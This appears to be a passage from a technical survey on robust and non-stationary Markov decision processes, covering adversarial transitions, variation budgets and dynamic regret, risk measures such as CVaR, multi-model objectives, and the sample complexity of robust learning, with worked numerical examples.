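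Hiding the state from nature matters only when nature is uncertain about it. If the chain starts in either state with equal probability, nature has to guess on the first step, and the value is 0.5 rather than the 0 it would be if nature could see the starting state. In general, nature has to track a belief, which is a probability distribution over the current state, and plan from that. Its task resembles a partially observable MDP, a well-studied problem in which the decision maker does not see the state directly.

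The agent can exploit nature's uncertainty too, and this can require a policy that changes with time. In a four-state example by Grand-Clément, nature does not know the starting state but can work out every later one. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent's best policy takes one of its actions with probability 5/8 at first and 1/2 afterwards, and guarantees 0.3125. The best policy that uses the same probability throughout guarantees only 0.3.

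### Limits on how far and how fast the model can change

Few real systems alternate between extremes on every step. An uncertainty set can reflect this in several ways, each of which limits a different aspect of how the transition probabilities change.

The oldest approach assumes that the model always stays close to a base model. Szita, Takács and Lőrincz (2002) studied MDPs whose transition probabilities may vary from step to step within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the base, and Csáji and Monostori (2008) also let the costs vary. Learning in such an environment does not settle on exact values, but it ends up close to the optimal values of the base model. For value iteration with rewards between 0 and 1, the transition term of the simulation lemma, $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, still bounds the remaining error when each sweep uses a different model within a total variation distance of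 $\varepsilon$ of the base. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the error is eventually at most 0.9, where values can range from 0 to 10. Lobel and Parr's sharper bound, which gives 0.83, also holds, because their overlap argument works step by step and does not require the model to stay the same.

As a machine wears out, its transition probabilities eventually leave any small neighbourhood of the original model, so a limit on their rate of change describes the machine better. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) used such a limit for an agent that knows the current model but not how it will evolve. Their planner searches a tree of future actions and assumes the worst evolution that the limit allows.

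The rate has to be very low before the agent can safely treat the current model as permanent. Suppose the transition probabilities move by at most $c$ per step in total variation. After $k$ steps they may be $ck$ away from the current model, so the chance that the real trajectory has departed from the predicted one by step $t$ is at most $c\,t(t-1)/2$. Adding up the discounted losses gives a bound on the error in the predicted value:

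$$c\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\frac{t(t-1)}2=\frac{c\,\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The bound grows with the cube of the horizon, whereas the bound for a constant model error grows with the square. At a discount factor of 0.9, a drift of 0.001 per step can change the value by up to 0.81 out of 10. At 0.99, the drift has to be as low as one millionth per step to keep the bound below 1 out of 100.

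Zouitine and co-authors (2024) also limit how much the environment can change per step in their time-constrained robust MDPs, which they use to train neural-network policies. The two-state chain illustrates how much such a limit matters. If $x$ can change by at most $L$ per step, the most damaging long-run pattern is to alternate between $\tfrac12-\tfrac L2$ and $\tfrac12+\tfrac L2$. The chain then earns $\tfrac12(1-L^2)$ per step after the first. This reduces the value from 4.99 to about 4.9 with $L=0.1$ and to about 3.6 with $L=0.5$, while an unlimited adversary reduces it to 0. In this example, nearly all of the worst-case loss therefore comes from very fast changes.

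One can also limit the number of times the model changes. In the three-state example, consider a policy that repeats its last action if that action led to the good state and otherwise switches to the other action. It fails once after each change, and early failures reduce the return the most. Its guarantee is 4.29 with no changes, 3.56 with one, 2.97 with two, 2.49 with three and 2.10 with four. This adaptive policy is therefore better than tossing a coin if the model changes at most three times. If the changes come at random, it is better as long as the model changes on fewer than half of the visits.

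Grand-Clément describes a similar restriction, Lightning Does Not Strike Twice, in which the probabilities can deviate from their nominal values only a limited number of times. The planner adds the number of past deviations to the state and solves the larger problem by dynamic programming. For the machine with a fast and a slow setting and a discount factor of 0.9, the nominal value is 52.6 and the robust value is 47.2. If nature can raise the failure probability on only one step, the best guarantee is 50.8, which the operator gets by running the machine slowly until that step has passed. If the operator ran it fast before then, nature would raise the probability immediately, and the value would be only $10+0.72\times52.6=47.9$. With ten possible deviations, the guarantee falls to 48.3.

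These calculations assume that the operator can tell when a deviation has occurred. Grand-Clément calls this an important limitation, because an agent usually sees only the next state, not the probabilities that produced it. For example, a single breakdown does not show whether its probability was 10% or 20%.

### Learning while the model changes

So far the agent has known the uncertainty set. An agent that starts without a model has to learn one from data that gradually go out of date. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, measure the total change over $T$ steps with a variation budget. For the transitions, it is

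$$B_p=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big\lVert P_{t+1}(\cdot|s,a)-P_t(\cdot|s,a)\big\rVert_1.$$

The budget $B_r$ for the rewards adds up the largest change in any expected reward in the same way. If a machine's failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02, it uses 0.02 of the transition budget, whether overnight or over a year. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) names this as the main advantage of the measure. If the probability rises and falls back 100 times, every rise and fall counts, for a total of 4. Some papers count only changes between episodes. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, puts no limit on the difference between two steps of the same episode.

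The usual measure of success is dynamic regret, the reward lost relative to a standard that changes along with the environment:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\rho_t^*-\mathbb E[r_t(s_t,a_t)]\big).$$

Here $\rho_t^*$ is the best undiscounted long-run average reward an agent could earn if the model of step $t$ lasted forever. An agent that does not know the future could in principle do better than this standard, but Cheung and colleagues show that its advantage is small when the budgets are small relative to $T$.

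Their algorithm forgets old data by means of a sliding window:

1. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from the last $W$ steps.
2. Put an L1 ball around each estimated distribution. Its radius is the usual statistical one plus an extra amount $\eta$.
3. Find the model in these sets with the highest possible average reward, and follow its optimal policy.
4. Start again at step 1 after at most $W$ steps, or earlier if the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

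In the third step, the algorithm picks the best model in the set, whereas a robust planner would pick the worst. This optimism makes the agent try actions it knows little about. It keeps total regret low over a long run but does not protect the agent from a bad outcome along the way.

The extra radius $\eta$ deals with a problem that does not arise in bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. Consider two states with two actions each, and two possible models. In each state, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the other state, but the two actions swap roles between the models. An agent that knows the current model can therefore always cross in one step. Cheung and colleagues construct a sequence of changes in which the agent tries every action mostly at times when that action stays put. After a window of 100 steps, the estimated probability of crossing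 is at most 1/26 for each action. Crossing takes about 26 steps under the averaged model, although this was never true. An agent that plans with this model may conclude that crossing is not worthwhile. Widening the sets by $\eta$ adds models in which crossing is easy.

The window length is a compromise. A longer window reduces the noise in the estimates, which adds about $T/\sqrt W$ to the regret, but it also includes more outdated data, which adds about $BW$, where $B$ is the total budget. In a bandit these are the only two terms. The best window is then about $(T/B)^{2/3}$ steps, and the regret grows as $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Widening the sets adds a further $T\eta+BW/\eta$, which is about $\sqrt{BWT}$ at the best $\eta$. Balancing this with the noise gives a shorter window of about $\sqrt{T/B}$ steps and a higher regret of $B^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. The full bound for $S$ states and $A$ actions, up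 to constants and logarithmic factors, is

$$D\,(B_r+B_p+1)^{1/4}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4}.$$

$D$ is the largest diameter among the successive models, where a model's diameter is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect.

The average regret per step therefore goes to zero if the environment changes slowly enough, but the bound is weak at realistic sizes. With 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 5 and a total budget of 1, the bound on the regret per step, ignoring constants, is 1.2 after a million steps. This is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. After 100 million steps the bound is 0.39. The recommended window for a million steps is about 14,000 steps, or 700 observations for each state-action pair if the agent visits them equally often.

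### Unknown budgets, restarts and change detection

The best window depends on the variation budget, which the designer rarely knows. A window chosen without knowing the budget gives a regret bound that grows in proportion to it and becomes meaningless once the budget reaches $T^{1/4}$, or about 32 for a million steps. Cheung and colleagues solve this by dividing time into blocks. At the start of each block, a second algorithm chooses a window length and an amount of widening from a list, restarts the learner with them, and records the reward when the block ends. It gradually favours the choices that earned the most reward. The regret rate is the same as when the budget is known.

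Other papers apply the idea to larger problems. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* uses it for MDPs described by a limited number of features. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (2023) proposes a similar scheme for more flexible models but leaves the proof to future work.

If the model changes abruptly at a few unknown times and is constant in between, restarting an ordinary learning algorithm at regular intervals is enough. With $\ell$ changes and $N$ intervals over $T$ steps, at most $\ell$ intervals contain a change, and in the worst case the agent loses all the reward in them, a total of $\ell T/N$. In each of the other intervals, the regret grows with the square root of the interval's length, which adds up to about $\sqrt{NT}$. The best number of intervals is about $\ell^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, which gives a total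 regret of order $\ell^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For 5 changes in a million steps, that is roughly 290 intervals of 3,400 steps each. Most of the restarts are unnecessary and discard data that is still valid.

An agent that can detect changes needs to restart only when it detects one. Wei and Luo (2021) run copies of an ordinary learning algorithm on several time scales and restart when the observed rewards are inconsistent with a constant environment. For problems divided into episodes, the regret is of order $\sqrt{\ell T}$ or $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, whichever is smaller. The method doesn't need to know the number of changes $\ell$ or the budget $B$. According to Cheung and colleagues, $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate for bandits. With 5 changes in a million steps, and ignoring constants, $\sqrt{\ell T}$ is about 2,200 and the rate for regular restarts is about 17,000.

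Detecting a change in transition probabilities takes time. An operator needs about 1,550 observations to tell a failure probability of 0.02 from one of 0.01 with a 5% chance of error either way. The agent acts on the wrong model while the operator collects them.

### When an adversary chooses the transitions

All of these regret bounds become useless if the environment changes by a fixed amount on every step, because the variation budget then grows in proportion to $T$. If only the rewards change, the agent can still do about as well on average as the best single policy in hindsight. With fixed, known transitions, the set of achievable visit frequencies never changes and the return is linear in those frequencies, so the agent can use standard methods for repeated linear decisions. The regret of these methods against the best fixed policy grows only with $\sqrt T$, even if an adversary picks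 the rewards.

When transitions are adversarial, learning to do as well as the best policy in hindsight can take a number of episodes that is exponential in their length. Suppose each episode has 20 steps, and the agent presses one of two buttons at each step. The episode ends in either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0, and the uncertainty set allows either. Suppose also that nature chooses the good state only when the agent has pressed one particular sequence. A policy that always presses this sequence would earn 1 in every episode, but the agent may have to try about a million sequences to find it, and each additional step doubles that number. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a similar theorem, in which regret is exponential in the length of the episode.

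They avoid this by defining regret as the shortfall from a robust value, which is the highest return that a policy could guarantee against the true uncertainty set. The agent does not know this set and has to learn it from a class of candidates. Nature may pick any distribution in the set at any time, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened. For example, a household robot may be able to learn fixed probabilities for its own movements, but only a set of possibilities for the behaviour of the people around it. In the button example, the robust value is 0 because nature could always choose the bad state, so an agent that never finds the sequence has no regret.

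This is a much lower standard, but the agent still benefits from learning. If several candidate sets are consistent with how the environment behaves, the agent has low regret against each of them, so its average return is close to or above the highest return that any of them guarantees. If the environment behaves more predictably than it has to, it is consistent with narrower candidate sets, and the agent gets a higher return.

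For episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ over $T$ episodes, again leaving out logarithmic factors. The previous bound was $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$. With 10 steps, 10 states and 5 actions, and ignoring constants, the average regret per episode falls below 1 after 500,000 episodes under the new bound and 50 million under the old one. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can achieve the same dependence on $T$. An efficient method exists when the agent can observe nature's choices, but Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural for their purposes.

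*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines the computational difficulty of problems with a single state. It contrasts robust bandit learning with smoothed online learning, where limits on the adversary are known to make efficient algorithms possible, given a subroutine that can optimise over the hypotheses. A robust bandit learner has to discover the set of distributions available to the adversary, which the learner in the smoothed setting already knows. But it only has to match the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is easier than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight.

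### Choosing between a fixed robust policy and adaptation

The choice depends mainly on how long the model stays the same compared with how long the agent takes to learn it. Let $m$ be the typical number of steps between changes and $n$ the number of steps the agent needs to recognise a change and adjust. Let $g_R$ be the reward per step that a fixed robust policy loses compared with the best policy for the current model, and $g_A$ the loss per step of an adaptive agent that has not yet adjusted. Once it has adjusted, its loss is close to zero. Adaptation is better on average when

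$$m\,g_R>n\,g_A.$$

In the three-state example, the agent learns the model from a single visit, so $n=1$. Choosing by coin toss loses half a unit per visit, and acting on the wrong model loses a full unit, so adapting is better if the model lasts for more than two visits on average. This agrees with the earlier result for random changes.

When transition probabilities change gradually, we can compare the error of an estimate from recent data with the width of the original uncertainty set. Suppose the failure probability of a fleet of machines lies between 0.01 and 0.02 and drifts by $c$ per observation. An average over the last $n$ observations has a sampling error of about $0.12/\sqrt n$ and lags behind the current probability by about $cn/2$. The sum of these two errors is smallest at $n=(0.12/c)^{2/3}$.

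If the probability takes 100,000 observations to cross its range, the best window is about 11,000 observations and the combined error is about 0.0017. Recent data then locate the probability much more precisely than the original range does, so the operator should adapt. If the crossing takes only 1,000 observations, the best window is about 520 and the error is about 0.008. The midpoint of the range is never off by more than 0.005, so recent data add almost nothing and the fixed robust policy is the better choice.

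When adaptation is worthwhile, it can be combined with robust planning. The designer centres the uncertainty set on the recent estimate, with a radius that covers the sampling error and the lag, and recomputes the robust policy as the estimate changes. In the slow-drift case, a set extending about 0.003 on either side of the estimate would cover nearly two standard errors plus the lag, and would still be narrower than the original range.

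This comparison of averages leaves out three advantages of the fixed policy. An adaptive agent learns partly by making mistakes, which is unacceptable if a mistake can destroy the machine. It must also keep trying actions it currently estimates to be worse, because an operator who always runs the machines slowly gets no data on whether running them fast has become safer. If the environment reacts to the agent's behaviour, a predictable adaptive policy can do worse than one that ignores the data, as when the value of the learning policy fell from 4.29 to 0.45.

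## Objectives less cautious than the worst case

A worst-case policy can give up much of the nominal performance. In the earlier example of a machine that had run for 100 steps without failing, the worst-case policy under the simple L1 bound left the machine off, for a value of 10, although running it had a nominal value of 100. In *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), Xu and Mannor raise this objection to worst-case analysis in general and propose weighing worst-case performance against nominal performance.

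The usual reply is that the uncertainty set, not the objective, causes the excess caution. When an exact binomial limit replaced the L1 bound, the machine's worst-case value was 25.5, so the operator would run it. Rectangularity also adds caution. Steimle points out in a doctoral thesis on MDPs with several candidate models that an (s,a)-rectangular set forces the planner to allow for every parameter taking its worst value at once. Ou and Bi note that s-rectangular sets generally give less conservative solutions.

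The reply is right about that machine, but a better uncertainty set doesn't fully solve the problem, because the max-min criterion compares policies only by how each performs in its worst model. It ignores how they differ in the rest of the set.

The earlier example had a machine with a fast and a slow setting, and a discount factor of 0.9. Here the mild model uses the machine's nominal failure probabilities (0.10 fast, 0.02 slow), and the severe model uses its worst-case ones (0.20 fast, 0.03 slow). The operator now has a third option, leasing the machine out for a guaranteed 4.8 per step, and must commit to one of the three.

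| Plan | Value in mild model | Value in severe model | Average, with severe at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run fast | 52.63 | 35.71 | 50.94 | 12.29 |
| Run slowly | 50.85 | 47.24 | 50.49 | 1.78 |
| Lease out | 48.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 4.63 |

Leasing has the best worst case, fast running the best average, and slow running the smallest regret.

### Averaging over several models

If the designer can put a weight $w_m$ on each model $m$, the obvious objective is the weighted average of the returns:

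$$\max_\pi\sum_m w_m V_m^\pi.$$

Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021), in *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, study this problem for cases where several credible sources disagree. Their main application is preventing heart attacks and strokes, where two established risk calculators give conflicting estimates for the same patient and the best treatment depends on which one the doctor uses. The weights can be equal, or they can come from expert judgement or a probability distribution. They often don't have to be precise. In the machine example, running fast has the best average when the severe model's weight is below 13%, and running slowly has the best average when it is between 13% and 79%.

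Averaging the returns gives a different result from averaging the models. With equal weights, fast running has an average return of 44.17, but a single model with the average failure probability of 0.15 gives 42.55. The average model would be right only if a new model were drawn at every step.

If only the rewards differ between models, the problem is an ordinary MDP with averaged rewards. Grand-Clément reports that if the transition probabilities differ, the problem is NP-hard even for two equally weighted models. It is hard because the agent must use the same policy in both. The best action in a state depends on which model the agent is probably in when it gets there, and this depends on its actions in other states.

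A policy with memory can do better, as in the three-state example of the last section, but finding the best one is even harder. Steimle proves that this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as the NP-hard problems, by turning a logical formula into a planning problem. Each clause of the formula becomes a model, and some of the agent's actions set variables to true or false. The agent can avoid a cost in every model only if its choices satisfy every clause at once.

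Exact methods for policies without memory have mostly used mixed-integer programs, in which yes-or-no variables encode the policy, according to *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2021). A faster alternative, branch and bound, first lets each model have its own policy, which gives an upper limit on the value, and then forces the policies to agree in one state after another. *Policy Based Branch and Bound* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) covers the infinite-horizon case.

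Solving the full problem is not always worth the effort. In Steimle's numerical experiments, the policy for the average model was often nearly optimal when the models lay close to their mean, and solving the full problem helped more when they were spread out. On small random problems, giving the policy memory added little to its value. Steimle also compared several objectives and found that the average model's policy did well on various measures and outperformed some more elaborate methods when those methods' assumptions failed.

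### Percentiles, mixtures and regret

An average can hide a small chance of a very bad model. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, instead maximise the return that the policy reaches with a chosen probability $1-\delta$ over the possible models:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_m\big(V_m^\pi\ge y\big)\ge1-\delta.$$

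This criterion requires a probability distribution over models, usually a Bayesian posterior. In a 2007 conference paper, Delage and Mannor describe the criterion as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of the uncertainty.

The computation is manageable when the transitions are known and the posterior for the rewards is Gaussian, with mean $\bar r$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A policy with visit frequencies $\mu$ then has a Gaussian return, and its 5th percentile is

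$$\mu^\top\bar r-1.645\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma\,\mu}.$$

This function is concave in $\mu$, so standard convex optimisation can maximise it. It also favours spreading risk. For example, an action whose reward has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 guarantees 0.67 per step at this level. Splitting the time equally between two such actions with independent errors guarantees 0.77.

The problem loses this structure when transitions are uncertain. One can then solve a robust problem over a Bayesian uncertainty set, which gives a safe but often loose bound on the percentile. Another option is to replace the posterior with a finite list of models and use integer programming. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) applies a percentile objective with uncertain costs and transitions to relief in slow-onset disasters.

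A percentile does not depend on how bad the excluded models are. If the severe model has a probability of 10% and $\delta$ is 20%, fast running scores 52.63 and is the best plan. It would score the same if the severe model destroyed the machine on the first step. Averaging over the worst 20% of models corrects this. The severe model makes up half of that 20% and the mild model the other half, so slow running is the best plan, scoring 49.05 against 48 for leasing and 44.17 for fast running.

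A designer with a nominal model but no distribution can mix its value with the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\;(1-\lambda)\,V^\pi_{\text{nominal}}+\lambda\min_{m}V^\pi_m.$$

When only the rewards are uncertain, linear programming can track how the best policy changes as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. Xu and Mannor use this to compute all the policies for which neither the nominal value nor the worst-case value can improve without making the other worse. With uncertain transitions, the mixture has the same difficulty as the weighted average, because the same policy is evaluated under at least two transition models.

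Mixing at every step is much easier. The expected next value becomes $(1-\lambda)\,\hat p^\top V+\lambda\min_p p^\top V$, which is the worst case over a smaller set, formed by moving each distribution $p$ part of the way back to $\hat p$. Ordinary robust value iteration can therefore solve it. This supports the view that a designer can often correct excessive caution by changing the set. But the two mixtures are not equivalent. With the mild model as the nominal one, slow running overtakes fast running at $\lambda=0.134$ if the operator mixes the total returns, and at $\lambda=0.089$ if the operator mixes at every step.

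Minimax regret compares a policy in each model with the best policy for that model:

$$\min_\pi\max_m\big(V_m^*-V_m^\pi\big).$$

Minimax regret needs a set of models but no probabilities. In the machine example, the minimax-regret policy avoids leasing, which does only 0.76 better than slow running under the severe model and gives up 2.85 if the mild model is correct. The planner first solves every model separately and then searches for one policy. According to Steimle, Ahmed and co-authors (2017) sampled a finite set of models and approximated the search with a mixed-integer program. They also proposed a measure that adds up one-step regrets, which dynamic programming can minimise.

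One drawback of ranking plans by their largest regret is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose plan X is worth 10 in one model and 4 in another, and plan Y is worth 7 and 6. Their largest regrets are 2 and 3, so X is better. Adding a plan Z worth 0 and 9 raises the largest regret of X to 5 and leaves that of Y at 3, so Y becomes the best choice. Z is not chosen because its own largest regret is 10.

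### Risk aversion as a worst case

The objectives above address uncertainty about the model. Someone who trusts the model completely may still want to avoid the risk of a low return. Osogami (2012) and Chow et al. (2015) connected this risk aversion to robust MDPs, and for many risk measures the risk-averse and robust objectives are mathematically equivalent.

Suppose an action leads to outcomes worth 100, 40 and 0 with probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The mean is 92.8. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5% is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. These consist of the whole 3% chance of getting 0 and 2 of the 7 percentage points for getting 40, so the CVaR is

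$$\frac{0.03\times0+0.02\times40}{0.05}=16.$$

Now let nature choose the probabilities instead, with the restriction that it may multiply each one by at most $1/0.05=20$. It can raise the probability of getting 0 from 0.03 to 0.60. It gives the remaining 0.40 to the outcome worth 40, and the expected value is again 16. In general,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_q\Big\{\sum_i q_iX_i:\;0\le q_i\le p_i/\alpha,\;\sum_i q_i=1\Big\}.$$

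Grand-Clément explains that every coherent risk measure has a set of probability distributions for which this equivalence holds. A measure is coherent if it meets four conditions. It does not fall when every outcome improves. Adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises the measure by that amount, and multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the measure by that number. The measure is also concave, so a blend of two gambles scores at least as high as the same blend of their scores. Percentiles can fail this last condition.

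The KL ball also has a counterpart, the entropic value at risk, with radius $-\ln\alpha$. The radius of 0.044 in the earlier examples corresponds to $\alpha=0.957$, which is very mild risk aversion. A level of 5% corresponds to a radius of 3.0. For the machine whose nominal chance of a minor fault was 0.1, a ball of that radius would include a distribution under which the fault is certain.

Despite this equivalence, a risk-averse policy isn't safe against every model error. Like the KL ball, the corresponding uncertainty set excludes any outcome to which the nominal model gives zero probability. The level $\alpha$ also expresses a dislike of bad luck, so the set may be too small to cover the likely error in the model.

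### Risk over many steps

With several steps, the planner can apply the risk measure to the total return or at every step, and the results may differ greatly. Suppose each of ten steps independently earns 1 with probability 0.95 and otherwise 0, without discounting. In the worst 5% of runs, the agent fails about 2.25 times on average, so the CVaR of the total return is about 7.75. Applying the same measure at each step gives 0, because the worst 5% of outcomes there are all failures. A return of 0 requires ten failures in a row, which has a probability of about one in ten trillion.

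The per-step version lets nature multiply the probability of a failure by 20 at every step. It is an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP, so robust value iteration can solve it. For the total return, the product of all the multipliers along a trajectory can be at most 20, so nature has to choose where to use them. This restriction links different states and times, which makes the uncertainty set non-rectangular, and nature's probabilities may depend on the whole history. Grand-Clément warns that such problems are typically hard to optimise.

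Per-step risk also depends on when the agent learns the result. Two of the steps above have a per-step value of 0. If a single draw at the start decided the total for both, with the same probabilities, the value would be 0.95. Two policies with identical distributions of total return can thus receive different scores. Grand-Clément cites a result that, under fairly general assumptions, only one family of measures allows step-by-step planning without this inconsistency. It is the entropic risk measure,

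$$-\frac1\theta\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{-\theta X}\big]=\min_q\Big\{\mathbb E_q[X]+\frac1\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)\Big\},$$

with the ordinary mean and the worst possible outcome as its limits. Nature may choose any reweighting $q$ here but pays a price for moving away from the nominal probabilities $p$. The measure is not coherent except in the two limits, since doubling every outcome does not double it.

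### Choosing among equally robust policies

Several policies can share the best robust value, so a designer who keeps the worst-case objective may still have to choose among them. Such ties arise easily when the uncertainty set is large. In the three-state example, every policy guaranteed 0 if nature could see the action first.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent starts in a state with reward 0 and tries to reach one with reward 1. One action gets it there with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0, the agent never leaves the first state, and every policy has value 0. For any other $\xi$ the second action is better. At $\xi=0.5$ and a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the second action has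 value 6.2, while always taking the first has value 4.5.

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every model of the set and strictly better in at least one. Abate and colleagues look for a policy that has the best robust value and that no other policy dominates. They prove that one always exists for s-rectangular sets, and find it by narrowing the candidates:

1. Compute all the policies with the highest robust value. If there is only one, stop.
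2. Among these, keep the policies with the highest value in the best model of the set. If only one remains, stop.
3. Otherwise, compare how fast the value rises in each state as the model moves from the worst towards the best, and keep the actions with the fastest rise. If a tie remains, make the corresponding comparison at the best model.

If only one policy remains after step 2, no other policy dominates it. A policy that dominated it would do at least as well in both the worst and the best case, so it would also remain after step 2.

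The experiments used a grid in which the agent sometimes slips and stays where it is. Each direction had two actions, one with a fixed slip probability and one whose slip probability could be the same or lower. Both had the same worst case, but only the second was best-effort. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, tended to return whichever action came first in the input. It chose the best-effort action in 85% to 90% of states when that action came first, and in 21% to 23% when it came last. With step 2 added, it chose that action in every state. Step 2 roughly doubled the running time for 100 states and increased it by about a tenth for 10,000. In a separate implementation for s-rectangular sets, with 900 states, step 2 increased the running time from 163 to 274 seconds, whereas comparing the slopes increased it only to 172.

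Abate and colleagues present these tests as a proof of concept. They built the ties into the grid, so the results do not show how often ties occur in practice or how much return the method adds. Near-ties may matter more, because step 1 discards a policy whose robust value is only 0.01 below the best, even if that policy is far better in every other model. Abate and colleagues leave this case to future work.

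For a finite list of models, Grand-Clément gives a simpler rule: among the policies with the best worst case, choose the one with the highest sum of returns. In one of his examples, one policy earns 1 in both models, and another earns 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Both have a worst case of 1, so the rule selects the second, which has the higher sum. This correction is unnecessary when the objective is a weighted average with positive weights on all models, because a dominated policy always has a lower average than the policy that dominates it.

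### Matching the objective to what is known

| What the user knows | Suitable objective | Computation with uncertain transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounds for each state-action pair | Worst case, with a best-effort choice among ties | Robust value iteration and a further pass |
| The same bounds and a trusted nominal model | Mixture of nominal and worst case at every step | Robust value iteration on a smaller set |
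| A few scenarios without probabilities | Minimax regret, or the worst case over the list | Hard in general; exact only for small problems |
| A few scenarios with rough weights | Weighted average of returns | NP-hard with two models; good approximations exist |
| A credible prior over models | Percentile, or average over the worst share of models | Usually approximate |

When only bounds are known, there is no basis for an average, since treating all values within the bounds as equally likely is itself a strong assumption. The choice is then between regret and the worst case. The worst case is the relevant measure if the operator goes bankrupt below a fixed return, but regret is closer to the real concern if someone will later compare the result with what was achievable.

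When there are only a few scenarios, a good first step is to solve each one separately and evaluate every resulting policy in all of them. This takes little computation and produces a table like the one for the machine. Sometimes one policy is close to the best in every scenario. When there is a prior over the models, the policy for the average model is a sensible benchmark because it did well in Steimle's comparisons. A more cautious objective should improve on that policy in the bad models by enough to justify doing worse in the others.

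A prior is useful only if it is precise enough for the decision. The plan with the best average result for the machine changes when the severe model's probability passes 13%. An operator who knows only that this probability is between 5% and 20% should treat the two models as unweighted scenarios. The operator would then run the machine slowly under minimax regret, or lease it out under the worst-case objective.

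## Learning a robust policy from samples

The methods so far assume that the planner knows the nominal transition probabilities. A learner has to estimate them from observed transitions. Those transitions come from the nominal environment, but the robust value depends on the worst model in the uncertainty set around it, and the learner never observes transitions from that model.

Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This works because the value of one observed next state is an unbiased estimate of the expected next value. However, one observation is not enough to estimate the worst-case expected value in the same way. In the earlier machine example, the next states were worth 50 and 40, with nominal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball of radius 0.044 gave a worst case of 48. If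 a learner draws this ball around a single observation, the ball contains only that observation, because it excludes unseen outcomes. The estimates are then 50 nine times out of ten and 40 otherwise, so they average to the nominal value of 49 instead of the worst case of 48.

More observations per update reduce this bias but do not remove it. For total variation, KL and chi-square balls, the worst-case value is a convex function of the nominal probabilities, so its estimate is, on average, too high or at best correct. With ten observations in the example, there is a 35% chance that no fault appears, and if none does, the estimated worst-case value under KL is 50.

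The severity of the problem depends on how the learner gets its data. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings: a simulator that the learner can query at any state-action pair, a fixed dataset, and live interaction.

### Sampling from a simulator

With a simulator, the standard method is to estimate first and plan afterwards:

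1. Draw $N$ next states for every state-action pair.
2. Use their observed frequencies as the nominal probabilities.
3. Put a ball of radius $\rho$ around each estimated distribution.
4. Run robust value iteration on these sets.

Here the radius represents the mismatch between the simulator and the real system, so it does not shrink as $N$ grows. The sample complexity is the total number of draws needed to learn a policy whose robust value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every state. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives it for two types of ball. In the table, $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The formulas assume rewards between 0 and 1 and omit constants and logarithmic factors. The example has 100 state-action pairs, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon=1$.

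| Problem | Sufficient number of samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $10^8$ |
| Total variation ball | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\varepsilon^2}$ | $10^7$ for $\rho=0.1$ |
| Chi-square ball | $\dfrac{SA(1+\rho)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$ | about $10^{10}$ for $\rho=1$ |

Earlier upper bounds grew with the square of the number of states, while the lower bounds grew linearly. Shi and colleagues closed this gap for total variation by proving that no method can do better than the formula in the table. For chi-square, their upper and lower bounds match only when the radius is around 1.

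Robust learning is easier under total variation because nature can move a share $\rho$ of the probability to the worst state from every state, which shortens the effective horizon. The best state can therefore be worth at most $1/(1-\gamma(1-\rho))$ more than the worst, which is 9.2 in the example instead of 100. Sampling errors do less damage because they matter only when next states differ in value, and here they differ less. However, an error of 1 is a larger share of this range, about 11%. By the same formulas, ordinary learning would need fewer than a million samples to get within 11% of its own range.

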